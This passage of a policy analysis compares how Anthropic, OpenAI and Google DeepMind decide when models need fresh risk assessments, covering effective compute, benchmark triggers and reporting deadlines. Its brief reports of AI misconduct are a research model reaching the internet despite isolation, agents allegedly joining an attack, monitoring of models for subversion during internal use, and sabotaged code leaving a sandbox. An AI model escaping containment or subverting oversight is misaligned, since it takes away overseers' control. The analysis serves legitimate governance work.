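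The two readings therefore differ less in practice than one would expect from the argument, but the difference matters to an auditor, who would have a report to examine under one reading and only a decision that no report was necessary under the other. That decision also depends on a capability that OpenAI had placed among its Research Categories, and OpenAI said some of those categories needed more work before anyone could measure them rigorously.

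OpenAI had almost ten months to fix the sentence before the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published at the same time as the framework, says that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the internal safeguards and adds in a footnote that they might apply only with long-range autonomy.

Outsiders could not establish whether the internal deployment was large-scale either. OpenAI's launch announcement described staff using early versions of the model to debug its own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. This internal use was important, but neither the announcement nor the framework includes a measure of its scale. No court appears to have ruled on the Midas Project's claim.

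### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026, OpenAI described separate stages for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move between them. This gives outsiders more to check, because staff use now begins at a defined point, after a review, whether or not anyone calls the agent significant.

The first two stages differ partly in what a model can access. OpenAI trains models in environments without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In internal deployment, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI acknowledges that this stage carries greater risk and relies more on alignment, system-level protections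 and live monitoring.

A reviewer could use those permissions to determine when the move happened. The access system should record the first time an employee connects a model to Slack or the company's real code, and a completed safety review should already exist by then. That date is much easier to establish than whether an agent was "significant".

Some work is hard to classify as either research or internal deployment. Suppose a model in a sandbox, with no access to real systems, writes the training code for its successor, and engineers copy the code out and use it. This is research if the classification depends on the sandbox, but internal deployment if it depends on whether the model is doing practical work for the company, as in OpenAI's description of employees using a model practically. Treating it as internal deployment is safer, because flawed or sabotaged code can do damage once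 it leaves the sandbox.

A model can also reach outside systems without anyone's permission. IT之家 reports that on September 20, 2026, a research model in training gained limited internet access despite its isolation, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. No employee had decided to deploy the model, so a review required before such a decision could not have applied. The triggers for this stage therefore have to include a model reaching any system outside its approved environment. When that happens, work has to stop until a new assessment is done.

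### Measuring the scale of internal use

"Large-scale" could refer to the number of employees using a model, the number of tokens it processes, what its tools let it change, or how long it works without human review. The same internal use can be large-scale by one of these measures but not by another. The four internal uses below are hypothetical examples.

| Internal use | Staff users | Tokens per day | What it can change | Human review |
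|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant for questions about company rules | 4,000 | 100 million | Nothing | A person reads each answer |
| Programming agent | 300 | 6 billion | Code, after approval | A person approves each change |
| Research agents | 6 | 20 billion | Code and training runs | Every three days |
| Agent that maintains access controls | 2 | 30 million | Who can enter company systems | Each morning |

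If "large-scale" meant at least 1,000 users, only the harmless assistant would qualify. User counts also stop being informative once everybody uses the tools. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own data, and at that level the count has almost no room to rise. One employee can also run hundreds of agents. The Attorney General of California alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, which would hardly have changed a count of staff users.

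A threshold of a billion tokens a day would include the programming and research agents. Token counts are convenient because the developer's servers already record them, and they roughly measure how much work a model is doing, but they don't measure how important that work is. A filter that reads every customer message may process more tokens than any research agent and have no power to act. The agent that maintains access controls would fall far below the threshold, although one bad change could open the company's systems to an intruder.

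That agent's permissions would identify it immediately. A clause could apply to any model able to change code, training runs, security settings or other models without a person's approval. Access records would show which models those were. The clause would also need to cover indirect access, because a model that can't change the training code may be able to instruct another model that can.

Autonomy is harder to measure because human approval can be a formality. An engineer who approves 500 changes an hour spends about seven seconds on each, so the agent is working almost alone, even though the log has a human name beside every change. A better measure is the share of consequential actions that a person examined before they took effect, with a minimum review time or a sample of approvals to show that the examination was real.

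Under Anthropic's minimum, the research agents would probably count as large-scale and fully autonomous, though a developer might argue that a review every three days makes them less than fully autonomous. The access-control agent does no research, so Anthropic would have to cover it through its general judgment about risk. OpenAI's phrase "large-scale internal deployment" might also miss it, because only two people use it. A clause based on permissions and human review would cover both kinds of agent. Token counts could serve as a second minimum, in case thousands of small, approved actions add up to something the reviewers never considered.

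The records for such a clause may soon exist. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development activity and use AI to search them for problems. thezvi reports that Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal use, with access to monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. To say that no model did so, Apollo will need a list of the models that were in internal use, with each model's start date and permissions.

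## How much more capable a model must be: "notably" and "significantly" more capable

A developer that keeps improving its models needs a rule for when an improvement makes the last assessment out of date. Anthropic's rule used a number until February 2026 and now uses the word "significantly". Google DeepMind also started with a number and later dropped it. The numbers were hard to measure, but the alternatives also have problems.

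### From "notably" to "significantly"

Under version 2.0 of its policy, effective October 15, 2024, Anthropic tested models in two stages. Staff first ran a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. If it was not, no further testing was necessary. If it was, they had to map the ways it could cause severe harm, test it for the abilities involved, try to draw out those abilities as a realistic attacker would, and forecast how much its results would improve with further training. Anthropic aimed to finish this comprehensive assessment within about a month.

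A model was notably more capable if it met at least one of two conditions:

1. Its performance on automated tests in risk-relevant fields had risen by the equivalent of four times the effective compute or more.
2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example with better prompts or tools.

Anthropic counted the second condition in months because it had no measure of how much these methods improve a model. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order an assessment when neither condition was met. Anthropic kept this clause in version 2.2, from May 2025.

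In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped both conditions and instead promised to publish a discussion whenever it released a model it determined to be "significantly more capable than any of the models" in its latest Risk Report. "Any" could mean every model in the report or just one of them, and nearly every new flagship is more capable than the weakest model in a report. Anthropic now compares the new model with "all models" whose risks it has publicly analysed, which removes that ambiguity. The change probably dates from version 3.3 in May 2026, whose changelog mentions a refined approach to these updates.

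| Version | Measure | Compared with | What comes due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 2.2 | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation | The last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment | A comprehensive assessment |
| 3.0 | "Significantly more capable" | Models in the latest Risk Report | A published discussion |
| 3.4 | "Significantly more capable" | All models for which Anthropic has publicly analysed the relevant risks | A published analysis |

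When the measure changed, the duty also changed, from running new tests to publishing an analysis. Anthropic would presumably need test results to make the analysis convincing, but the clause doesn't specify any.

### Anthropic's reasons

The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of a dangerous level. After the first year, Anthropic reported that its tests in one field were not designed to establish this buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions, and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. In 2024, version 2.0 replaced the buffer with informal forecasts because, Anthropic said, specific methods go out of date as research advances. Anthropic also extended the time limit from three months to six to give its teams time for better tests.

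The changelog gives no separate reason for dropping the fourfold figure in 2026. It describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a post in which Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. The policy does make one argument that might apply, which is that AI is developing too fast for Anthropic to specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. That is a good reason not to define a dangerous score years ahead, but a weaker reason to stop measuring the difference between two models that staff can test today.

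*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, defends the rewrite on other grounds, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The defence doesn't fit the fourfold rule especially well, because in the review of its first year Anthropic admitted to finishing an evaluation three days late and to several gaps in method, but not to missing a fourfold rise.

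### How to estimate effective compute

Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement in a pretrained model's performance equal to the gain from K times the baseline model's training compute. Researchers can estimate the increase as follows:

1. They train a series of models by the old method, each with a different amount of compute.
2. They measure each model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts a chosen set of text, and fit a curve of loss against compute.
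3. They measure the new model's loss on the same text.
4. They read off the curve how much compute the old method would have needed to do as well.
5. They divide that figure by the baseline model's compute.

The curve usually has the form L = E + A/C^α. Here L is the loss, C the compute, E a floor below which no model can go, A a constant, and α the rate at which more compute reduces the loss. If the baseline model has loss L₀ and the new one L₁, the increase in effective compute is

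K = ((L₀ − E) / (L₁ − E))^(1/α).

Suppose α is 0.05 and the baseline model's loss is 0.500 above the floor. A new model whose loss is 0.4665 above the floor has four times the effective compute, so reducing the loss above the floor by less than 7 percent is enough to trigger an assessment. The result is very sensitive to the fitted value of α. From the same data, a team that fitted an α of 0.06 would get 3.2 times instead of four, and a team that fitted 0.04 would get 5.7 times. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that measuring effective compute was an open research question, and it kept the option of replacing the metric.

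The result also depends on the choice of text. Anthropic planned to use a weighted combination of datasets from relevant fields such as coding and science, but its definition did not give the weights. If a new model gained the equivalent of 8 times the compute in coding and 1.5 times in biology, the geometric average would be 3.5 with equal weights, and no assessment would be due. If coding counted twice as much as biology, the average would be 4.6, and an assessment would be due.

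The definition covers pretrained models, so it leaves out most of what happens in post-training. Anthropic's footnote links to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues, 2023), which surveys post-training techniques. Most of them improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A single technique could therefore improve a model more than the fourfold step would, yet Anthropic's rule counted only how long such techniques had been accumulating.

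### The same successor at different rates of progress

Outsiders rarely have a developer's loss curves, but they can make a rougher estimate of the increase in effective compute by multiplying the growth in training compute by an assumed gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer releases a successor five months after its last fully assessed model, with 2.2 times the training compute. If algorithms become r times as efficient each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.2 × r^(5/12).

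| Annual improvement in algorithms | Where the figure comes from | Increase in effective compute | Assessment due at 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | Ho and colleagues, slow end | 2.8 | No |
| 2.8 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 3.4 | No |
| 3 times | Round figure | 3.5 | No |
| 4 times | Amodei's guess | 3.9 | No |
| 5.3 times | Ho and colleagues, fast end | 4.4 | Yes |
| 6 times | Round figure | 4.6 | Yes |

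Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that, for models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 14 months). That interval is equivalent to efficiency gains of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year. The answer changes at about 4.2-fold a year, well inside the published range, so two reviewers could use the same compute records and respectable sources and reach opposite conclusions.

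There is also no single rate of algorithmic progress that applies to every model. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They could explain less than a 100-fold gain from small-scale experiments and earlier literature. Much of the rest came from the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with scale. They concluded that algorithms had improved far more slowly for small models than people had assumed, and that the measured gain depends strongly on which model is used as the reference.

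An industry average can also be wrong for a particular company. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was confident that growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research was. The speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

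In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress by imagining a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold scaleup. At the ninefold rate, a fourfold rise takes 7.6 months, so the old six-month condition would have applied first. At the doubled rate, it takes 3.8 months. A compute-based trigger therefore requires more frequent assessments when progress speeds up, without any change to the policy. Anthropic could fairly object that this would bring back the rushed testing it complained of in 2024.

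If compute still grew only threefold a year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to reach 81. The successor in the table would then have 8.7 times the effective compute of the last assessed model instead of 3.5. These figures illustrate Anthropic's footnote and don't measure its progress, but they show how much an outsider could underestimate a model by using the industry average.

METR needed internal data to notice the change. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who says METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and the company's own estimates of its models' progress. McCandlish accepts that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says they protect commercially sensitive information that could also help others go faster. An outsider with METR's access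 could have applied the fourfold rule, but a reader of the published report still couldn't.

Elsewhere in its policy, Anthropic still relies on a judgment about its rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which the company determined that it had met its threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had described that model as below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about the company's expected progress. But anyone applying either to a release would need to know how Anthropic measured progress.

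### How large the step should be

A fourfold step made sense alongside the sixfold buffer. If tests showed that a model was at least a factor of six below a dangerous level, its successors could advance by a factor of four before the next assessment and still be at least a factor of 1.5 below that level. But if the model was really only a factor of three below, a successor could pass the dangerous level before anyone had to assess it. When Anthropic found that it could not establish the buffer with confidence, the fourfold step lost much of its justification, although it was still a definite rule.

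Anthropic partly recognised this in version 2.0. If an assessment placed a model just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. A clause could apply the same idea to every model by basing the allowed increase on how far below the threshold the last full assessment placed it. Harmless models would then need less testing than dangerous ones. For example, if the allowed increase were half the remaining gap, a model judged to be a factor of eight below the threshold could increase fourfold before its successor needed an assessment, while one judged to be a factor of three below could increase only 1.5-fold.

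The distance is hard to estimate. A developer could give a range and use its lower end, which would also reward the developer for better measurements.

### Which model to compare with

Suppose a developer fully assesses one model. It then releases four more without a full assessment, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the model before it.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the last fully assessed model |
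|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Third | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 5.1 |

If the developer compares each model with the previous release, the increase never reaches fourfold. If it compares each with the last fully assessed model, an assessment is due at the fourth release. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy used the last comprehensively assessed model, and a preliminary assessment didn't reset the comparison. The policy therefore avoided this kind of drift, as far as effective compute could measure it.

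Under version 3.4, the point of comparison moves every time Anthropic publicly analyses a model's risks, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document. This poses little problem if Anthropic publishes a thorough analysis with each of the four releases. But a few paragraphs that rely on tests of an earlier model would also count, and would raise the standard the next model has to exceed. By the fourth release, Anthropic could have a model 5.1 times beyond the last one it thoroughly analysed without having to publish an update between Risk Reports.

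The clause also combines different risks. It covers models for which Anthropic has analysed risks from chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment "or" automated research. Read literally, the clause includes a model in the comparison for biological weapons even if Anthropic has analysed only its misalignment risk. Anthropic could avoid this by comparing models separately for each risk, as the EU's Code of Practice does.

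If the strongest analysed model was available only to a few vetted customers, a weaker model could be released to everyone without a separate analysis, because this clause applies only to models that are significantly more capable. Many more people could misuse the weaker model, so a limit on changes in access has to cover this case.

A developer can also keep one fixed reference model. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. "Clearly" has no number either, but the threshold doesn't rise with each new release. After a few generations, though, every flagship will clearly exceed Opus 4.5 and need a report. Anthropic may have intended that. Under the same rule, a company that releases many small updates would eventually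 have to write reports for even the harmless ones.

### Google DeepMind's "material" increase

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set an even more permissive threshold than Anthropic's. The company aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The framework's second version, from February 2025, replaced both triggers with regular evaluation of the company's most powerful models and of any that might represent an exceptional increase in capabilities.

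Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, required a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A later version of the same model needed another assessment if it had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) adds a second condition. The company must also believe that the increase could materially undermine its justification for considering the model's risks acceptable. Suppose an update raises a model's score on a hacking test from 5 to 10 percent, when 75 percent would suggest danger. Under version 3.0, a further assessment would arguably have been due because the score had doubled. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind could reasonably conclude that the model is still far too weak for the increase to matter.

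That is a sensible allowance for harmless gains, but it works less well for models that are already dangerous. A higher score directly weakens a justification based on what the model can't do. But if the justification is that filters stop people from misusing the model, the company could argue that a stronger model behind the same filters is just as acceptable. That argument may be wrong, because a stronger model makes each filter failure more harmful, and a reviewer would want the company to address this.

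Google DeepMind has the better rule for comparisons because it measures an increase "relative to the last checkpoint subject to a critical capability assessment", so small updates can add up to a material increase. It makes these comparisons on various checkpoints when a post-training run ends, and considers a model's origin, size, kinds of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. The end of a run is a recorded event, so a reviewer could ask to see the comparison that followed it. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't define how large an increase must be to count as "material", and it makes lightweight tests of dangerous capabilities optional at this stage.

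### An index, a set score or any record

Developers could replace effective compute with test results, which are easier to collect and include the effects of post-training. For example, a developer could promise a full assessment whenever a model scored at least ten points higher than the last fully assessed model on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anyone with the scores could check whether a model had reached that threshold. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is one such index. It uses results from many models to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, and treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as a function of the gap between the two.

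But an index can hide a large gain in one area of risk. On OpenAI's test with flaws in Chrome and V8, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 22 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra. In a simple average of twenty benchmarks, that would add only 1.1 points. A broad index may also give little weight to biology or hacking because few public benchmarks cover them. A separate index for each area of risk, like the one Epoch AI built from cybersecurity benchmarks, avoids much of this problem.

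Another option is a set score on a named test. Anthropic made a similar commitment in version 2.0, promising further tests of a model's ability to automate AI research once it could independently do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A fixed level needs no reference model and cannot drift, but it works only once because nearly every later model will also be above it. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that confidently ruling out its next research threshold had become difficult and required assessments that were more subjective than it would like. A developer would need a series of increasing levels, with a new assessment due at each one.

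Developers also change the tests their policies name. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had replaced the placeholder tasks specified for its autonomy evaluation, and that its policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. The new tasks may well have been better, so a clause that names a test should explain how the developer may replace it, for instance by running both the old and new tests on the same model.

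The most cautious option is to require an assessment after any record score. Suppose a developer's new model is exactly as capable as each of its five earlier models. On each test, the new model has a one-in-six chance of getting the highest score by luck. If the developer runs twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one record is 97 percent. Under this rule, almost every release would need a full assessment. A record score would work better as a trigger for a second, larger run of the test that produced it.

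A new model can count as more capable than earlier ones under one comparison but not another. Suppose a developer has fully assessed two models. Model A scores 80 in biology and 40 in hacking, while Model B scores 50 and 75. A new model scores 75 in biology and 70 in hacking. Both scores are below the earlier highs, but its average is 72.5, compared with 60 for Model A and 62.5 for Model B. It may also be the first model that can carry out an attack requiring both skills. The phrase "significantly more capable than all models" doesn't specify whether to compare averages, individual skills or combinations of skills.

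The best of these triggers seems to be a fixed capability gain in any one area of risk, measured against the last fully assessed model. It catches large gains in one area, small gains that add up, and improvements from post-training. Developers should also keep an effective-compute trigger for large training runs, because it might catch a general improvement that the chosen tests miss.

### Saturation, noise and gaming

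A rise from 95 to 99 percent on a benchmark is only four points, but the model makes a fifth as many mistakes. Developers can account for this by measuring gains in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. On that scale, the rise from 95 to 99 percent is about twice as large as a rise from 50 to 70 percent. This helps only if the last few questions are sound. If 2 percent of the answer key is wrong, a score above 98 percent may reflect the test's errors more than the model's skill, so the developer needs a harder test before scores get that high.

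Random error also affects the result. Suppose a gain of 10 percentage points triggers an assessment, and each model attempts 200 tasks and succeeds at roughly half of them. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points. If the true gain is 12 points, the measured gain will fall below 10 about one time in three. A developer that ran the whole comparison three times and reported the lowest result would avoid the trigger 72 percent of the time.

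The developer can reverse the burden of proof, as with a repeat test of a changed checkpoint, by requiring an assessment unless the results rule out a gain of ten points. With 200 tasks per model and 95 percent confidence, the measured gain would have to be below 1.8 points to avoid an assessment. With 2,000 tasks, it could be as high as 7.4 points, so a larger test would exempt more harmless updates.

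If a trigger relies on an overall judgment of capability, people who have seen much of the same evidence can still disagree about whether a model has met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. METR had a private version of the report and extensive other internal data.

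The scores also depend on how the developer runs the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that comparisons of models' capabilities benefit from carefully chosen benchmarks and standard settings. The UK AI Security Institute found that letting models process more text can change their scores a great deal. If a developer gives the reference model 100 million tokens per attempt and its successor only 10 million, the scores might not show a real improvement.

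A developer that wants to avoid a fresh assessment would gain from a low score for the new model or a high one for the reference model. In marketing, the usual worry is that a developer raised its new model's score by training it on the test. Here, training the reference model on the test would make the new model's improvement look smaller. Giving the new model weak prompts or counting its refusals as failures would have the same effect. A clause can prevent much of this by fixing the tests, settings and number of runs before training ends, and by requiring the developer to rerun the reference model alongside the new one.

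If the developer advertises a higher score for the new model than the one it used to decide whether an assessment was due, the clause could also require it to test the reference model under the same conditions and decide again using the advertised score.

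## Assessment at fixed intervals: what starts the clock and what stops it

Triggers based on capability gains work only when a developer trains a new model and compares it with an old one. But a model can become more dangerous while its weights stay the same, because people find better prompts, build better tools around it and give it more computing time. A developer might find in January that its model completes 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks with the best methods then known. By July, outside programmers might have built an agent that lets the same model complete 45 percent. Because there is no new model, only a fixed date would prompt the developer to reassess the old one.

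A fixed date also means that nobody has to decide whether a change is significant. But it helps only if the new assessment uses current methods. If staff repeat January's tests with January's prompts, they will get 20 percent again.

Regular reports can also reveal changes in how a developer behaves. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that it had run exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters for eleven months. If only new releases triggered reports, this might never have been disclosed.

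### When three months are up

A promise to run tests "every three months" does not specify when the three months begin and end. For example, one round of tests might run from February 1 to February 21 and the next from May 1 to May 24.

| Interval runs from | Interval runs to | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the first round | Start of the second | May 1 | On time |
| End of the first round | End of the second | May 21 | Three days late |
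| End of the first round | Start of the second | May 21 | 20 days early |
| Start of the first round | End of the second | May 1 | 23 days late |

The end of a round is unclear. It could be the day the last test finishes, the day someone signs the written judgment, or the day the developer publishes it, and these can be weeks apart. Three months can also be as short as 89 days, starting on February 1, or as long as 92, starting on June 1.

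A clause also needs a grace period. Without one, a one-day delay caused by a broken server is as much a breach as skipping the assessment. The next deadline should still run from the date the last assessment was due. If a developer took two extra weeks every time and counted six months from the day it finished, it would be 12 weeks behind schedule after six rounds.

Outsiders could check the timing of assessments under a clause such as "We will publish a full assessment of every model we offer by March 1 and September 1 each year. If we are late, we will publish the reason by the due date and the assessment within 14 days."

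### Three days late

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, required evaluations every three months as well as after a fourfold rise in effective compute. In October 2024, Anthropic published the first review of its compliance with the policy and reported that it had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says that staff used the three days to improve the evaluations, and that the results still showed the models were sufficiently far from the danger thresholds. Anthropic judged that the delay posed minimal risk. It concluded from the review as a whole that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its compliance better.

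Anthropic called the old definition of the interval ambiguous, said the new policy clarified it, and extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". In the policy's changelog, Anthropic also attributes less thorough testing to the shorter interval. Neither of Anthropic's accounts of the missed deadline gives the dates of the evaluations or explains what was ambiguous, so an outsider can't check the three-day figure.

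Anthropic had previously treated three months as the deadline for finishing its evaluations. Under version 2.0, the six-month mark instead triggered an assessment, which the company aimed to finish about a month later. Two completed assessments could therefore be about seven months apart.

The obvious objection is that Anthropic missed a deadline by three days and then gave itself three more months, when a one-week grace period would have covered the delay. Outsiders can't rely for long on a rule that a company can relax whenever it proves inconvenient. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues more broadly that the 2026 rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

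The miss was small, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily. Its reason for the longer interval also doesn't depend on the miss. Quarterly testing could have been too frequent even if every round had finished on time, and two careful assessments a year may well find more than four hurried ones.

But a longer interval doesn't prevent rushing by itself. A team that starts three weeks before a six-month deadline still has only three weeks to do the assessment. Anthropic could have set a minimum time for testing, or kept a short check every three months and required the full assessment every six. The change was defensible in 2024, but Anthropic chose the new deadline itself after missing the old one, and it published little that would let others judge whether six months was right.

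### Risk Reports and their coverage dates

Anthropic's current policy sets an interval for publishing reports, not for running tests. A Risk Report is due every three to six months and covers Anthropic's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report may mention later developments, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that it will cover them completely.

Anthropic introduced coverage dates in version 3.4 of its policy, effective July 8, 2026. It wanted the reports to be more thorough than its system cards and to stay applicable for several months, and said this would be easier if staff didn't have to add very recent changes at short notice. Company accounts similarly describe a firm's position on one date and are published some weeks later. Anthropic seems to have missed a sentence in the policy's introduction, where it still promises information about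 its models "at the time of publication".

The two periods add up. In a year that isn't a leap year, the longest wait could look like this:

1. December 31 is the coverage date of a Risk Report.
2. On January 1, Anthropic releases a new model.
3. On January 30, it publishes the report, which doesn't have to cover the new model.
4. On July 30, six months later, the next report is due.

Anthropic can wait 210 days to produce the January model's first Risk Report, unless it determines that the model is significantly more capable than the models already analysed. In that case, it must provide a separate analysis at release.

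A short-lived model might never appear in a Risk Report. The July report covers models that are publicly deployed on its coverage date, which could be June 30. If Anthropic withdrew the January model on June 29, the model would have been available for 179 days without being deployed on either coverage date. Anthropic could fix this by having each report cover every model deployed at any time since the previous coverage date.

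Anthropic has met its publication deadline so far, but there has been only one interval to check. It published the first Risk Report in February 2026 under version 3 of the policy, which took effect on February 24. Even if the report came out on the first day, the second was not due until August 24. Anthropic published it on August 14.

The second report's coverage date was July 15, exactly 30 days before publication and one week after the rule allowing the gap took effect. Claude Opus 5 came out in late July, after the coverage date but before publication, so the report did not have to cover it. The next report is due by February 14, 2027, so Opus 5 could go more than six months without appearing in one. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month-old coverage date would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like "quite a while".

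These models are still examined, because Anthropic also publishes system cards for new models. A Risk Report adds an overall assessment of the risk and an explanation of whether the benefits justify it. Those judgments can change between reports. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report raised the estimated risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

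The date of publication can also be unclear if a report is later revised. When METR (2026) published an updated review of part of the February report in May, it expected Anthropic to change the public version. If a revised report restarted the interval, a developer could postpone its next report by editing the last one. Anthropic did not do this, but its policy doesn't specify that the interval runs from first publication.

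### Six months at the pace of 2026

A 210-day wait is long enough for a model to be replaced before its first Risk Report is due. Between July 15 and November 9, Anthropic released Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, among other models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November.

The companies are progressing faster internally than their public releases suggest. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's findings about three unreleased Anthropic models. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The August report covered Model 2, but Models 3 and 4 finished training after its coverage date.

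METR estimated that Anthropic's capability scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in 210 days as it used to make in 399 (315 to 588 across the confidence interval). To keep the progress between reports to what it used to make in six months, Anthropic would have to publish one about every 3.2 months, close to the interval it gave up in 2024.

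Anthropic's old argument against a short interval still applies, because careful testing takes time however fast the models improve. But waiting now has greater drawbacks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei called a six-week delay to the company's next pretraining run substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The longest wait under the Risk Report rule is five times that delay.

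Amodei also proposes a law requiring companies to assess risks before they start training new frontier models or deploy them internally. The interval between reports would then matter less, because a new model would trigger an assessment regardless of the schedule. Companies would still need to report periodically on older models and on changes in their own conduct.

### "Within 30 days of determining"

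Anthropic's 30-day limit for publishing an analysis of an unusually risky internal model starts when the company determines that the model's risks are significantly greater. The policy sets no deadline for that determination, so the 30 days have no fixed start.

For example, staff might start using a model on March 1, notice worrying signs in April and bring them to a meeting on June 10, where Anthropic makes its determination. Anthropic could publish the analysis on July 10, 131 days after the model entered use, and still be on time. If the meeting took place in September instead, Anthropic could publish nothing in July without being in breach. The next scheduled Risk Report might also leave the model out, because it covers most internal models only if Anthropic has made a similar determination by the time of publication.

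Anthropic has not always immediately noticed when the development of its models accelerated significantly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the company's share prospectus. The company warned that it might fail to recognise such acceleration in time in the future.

The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how far apart the possible dates can be. METR thinks Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. According to Zinner, an amended prospectus later stated that the company "may imminently meet" it, and a second amendment on November 10, 118 days after July 15, reported a determination that it had. Because the determination rested on expected future models, Anthropic may not have been late by its own account. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating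 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also concluded from the evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The November 10 determination did not by itself start the 30 days, because the 30-day clause requires a determination about a particular model in internal use. Five days earlier, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat. He gave no exact date and did not present the report as an analysis due under the clause.

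Anthropic could fix the clause by starting the count at an event its systems already record, such as the first time staff use a model for practical work. It could promise to decide within 14 days of that event whether the model poses significantly greater risks, and to publish any analysis within another 30 days. In the example, the decision would be due on March 15 and the analysis on April 14. Staff will learn more as they use the model, so the company would also need to reconsider the decision at fixed intervals, perhaps once a month.

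### The legal schedules

The EU's Code of Practice also uses a six-month interval. A developer that follows the Code must send the European AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model among its most capable on the market. The Code excuses the developer in three cases:

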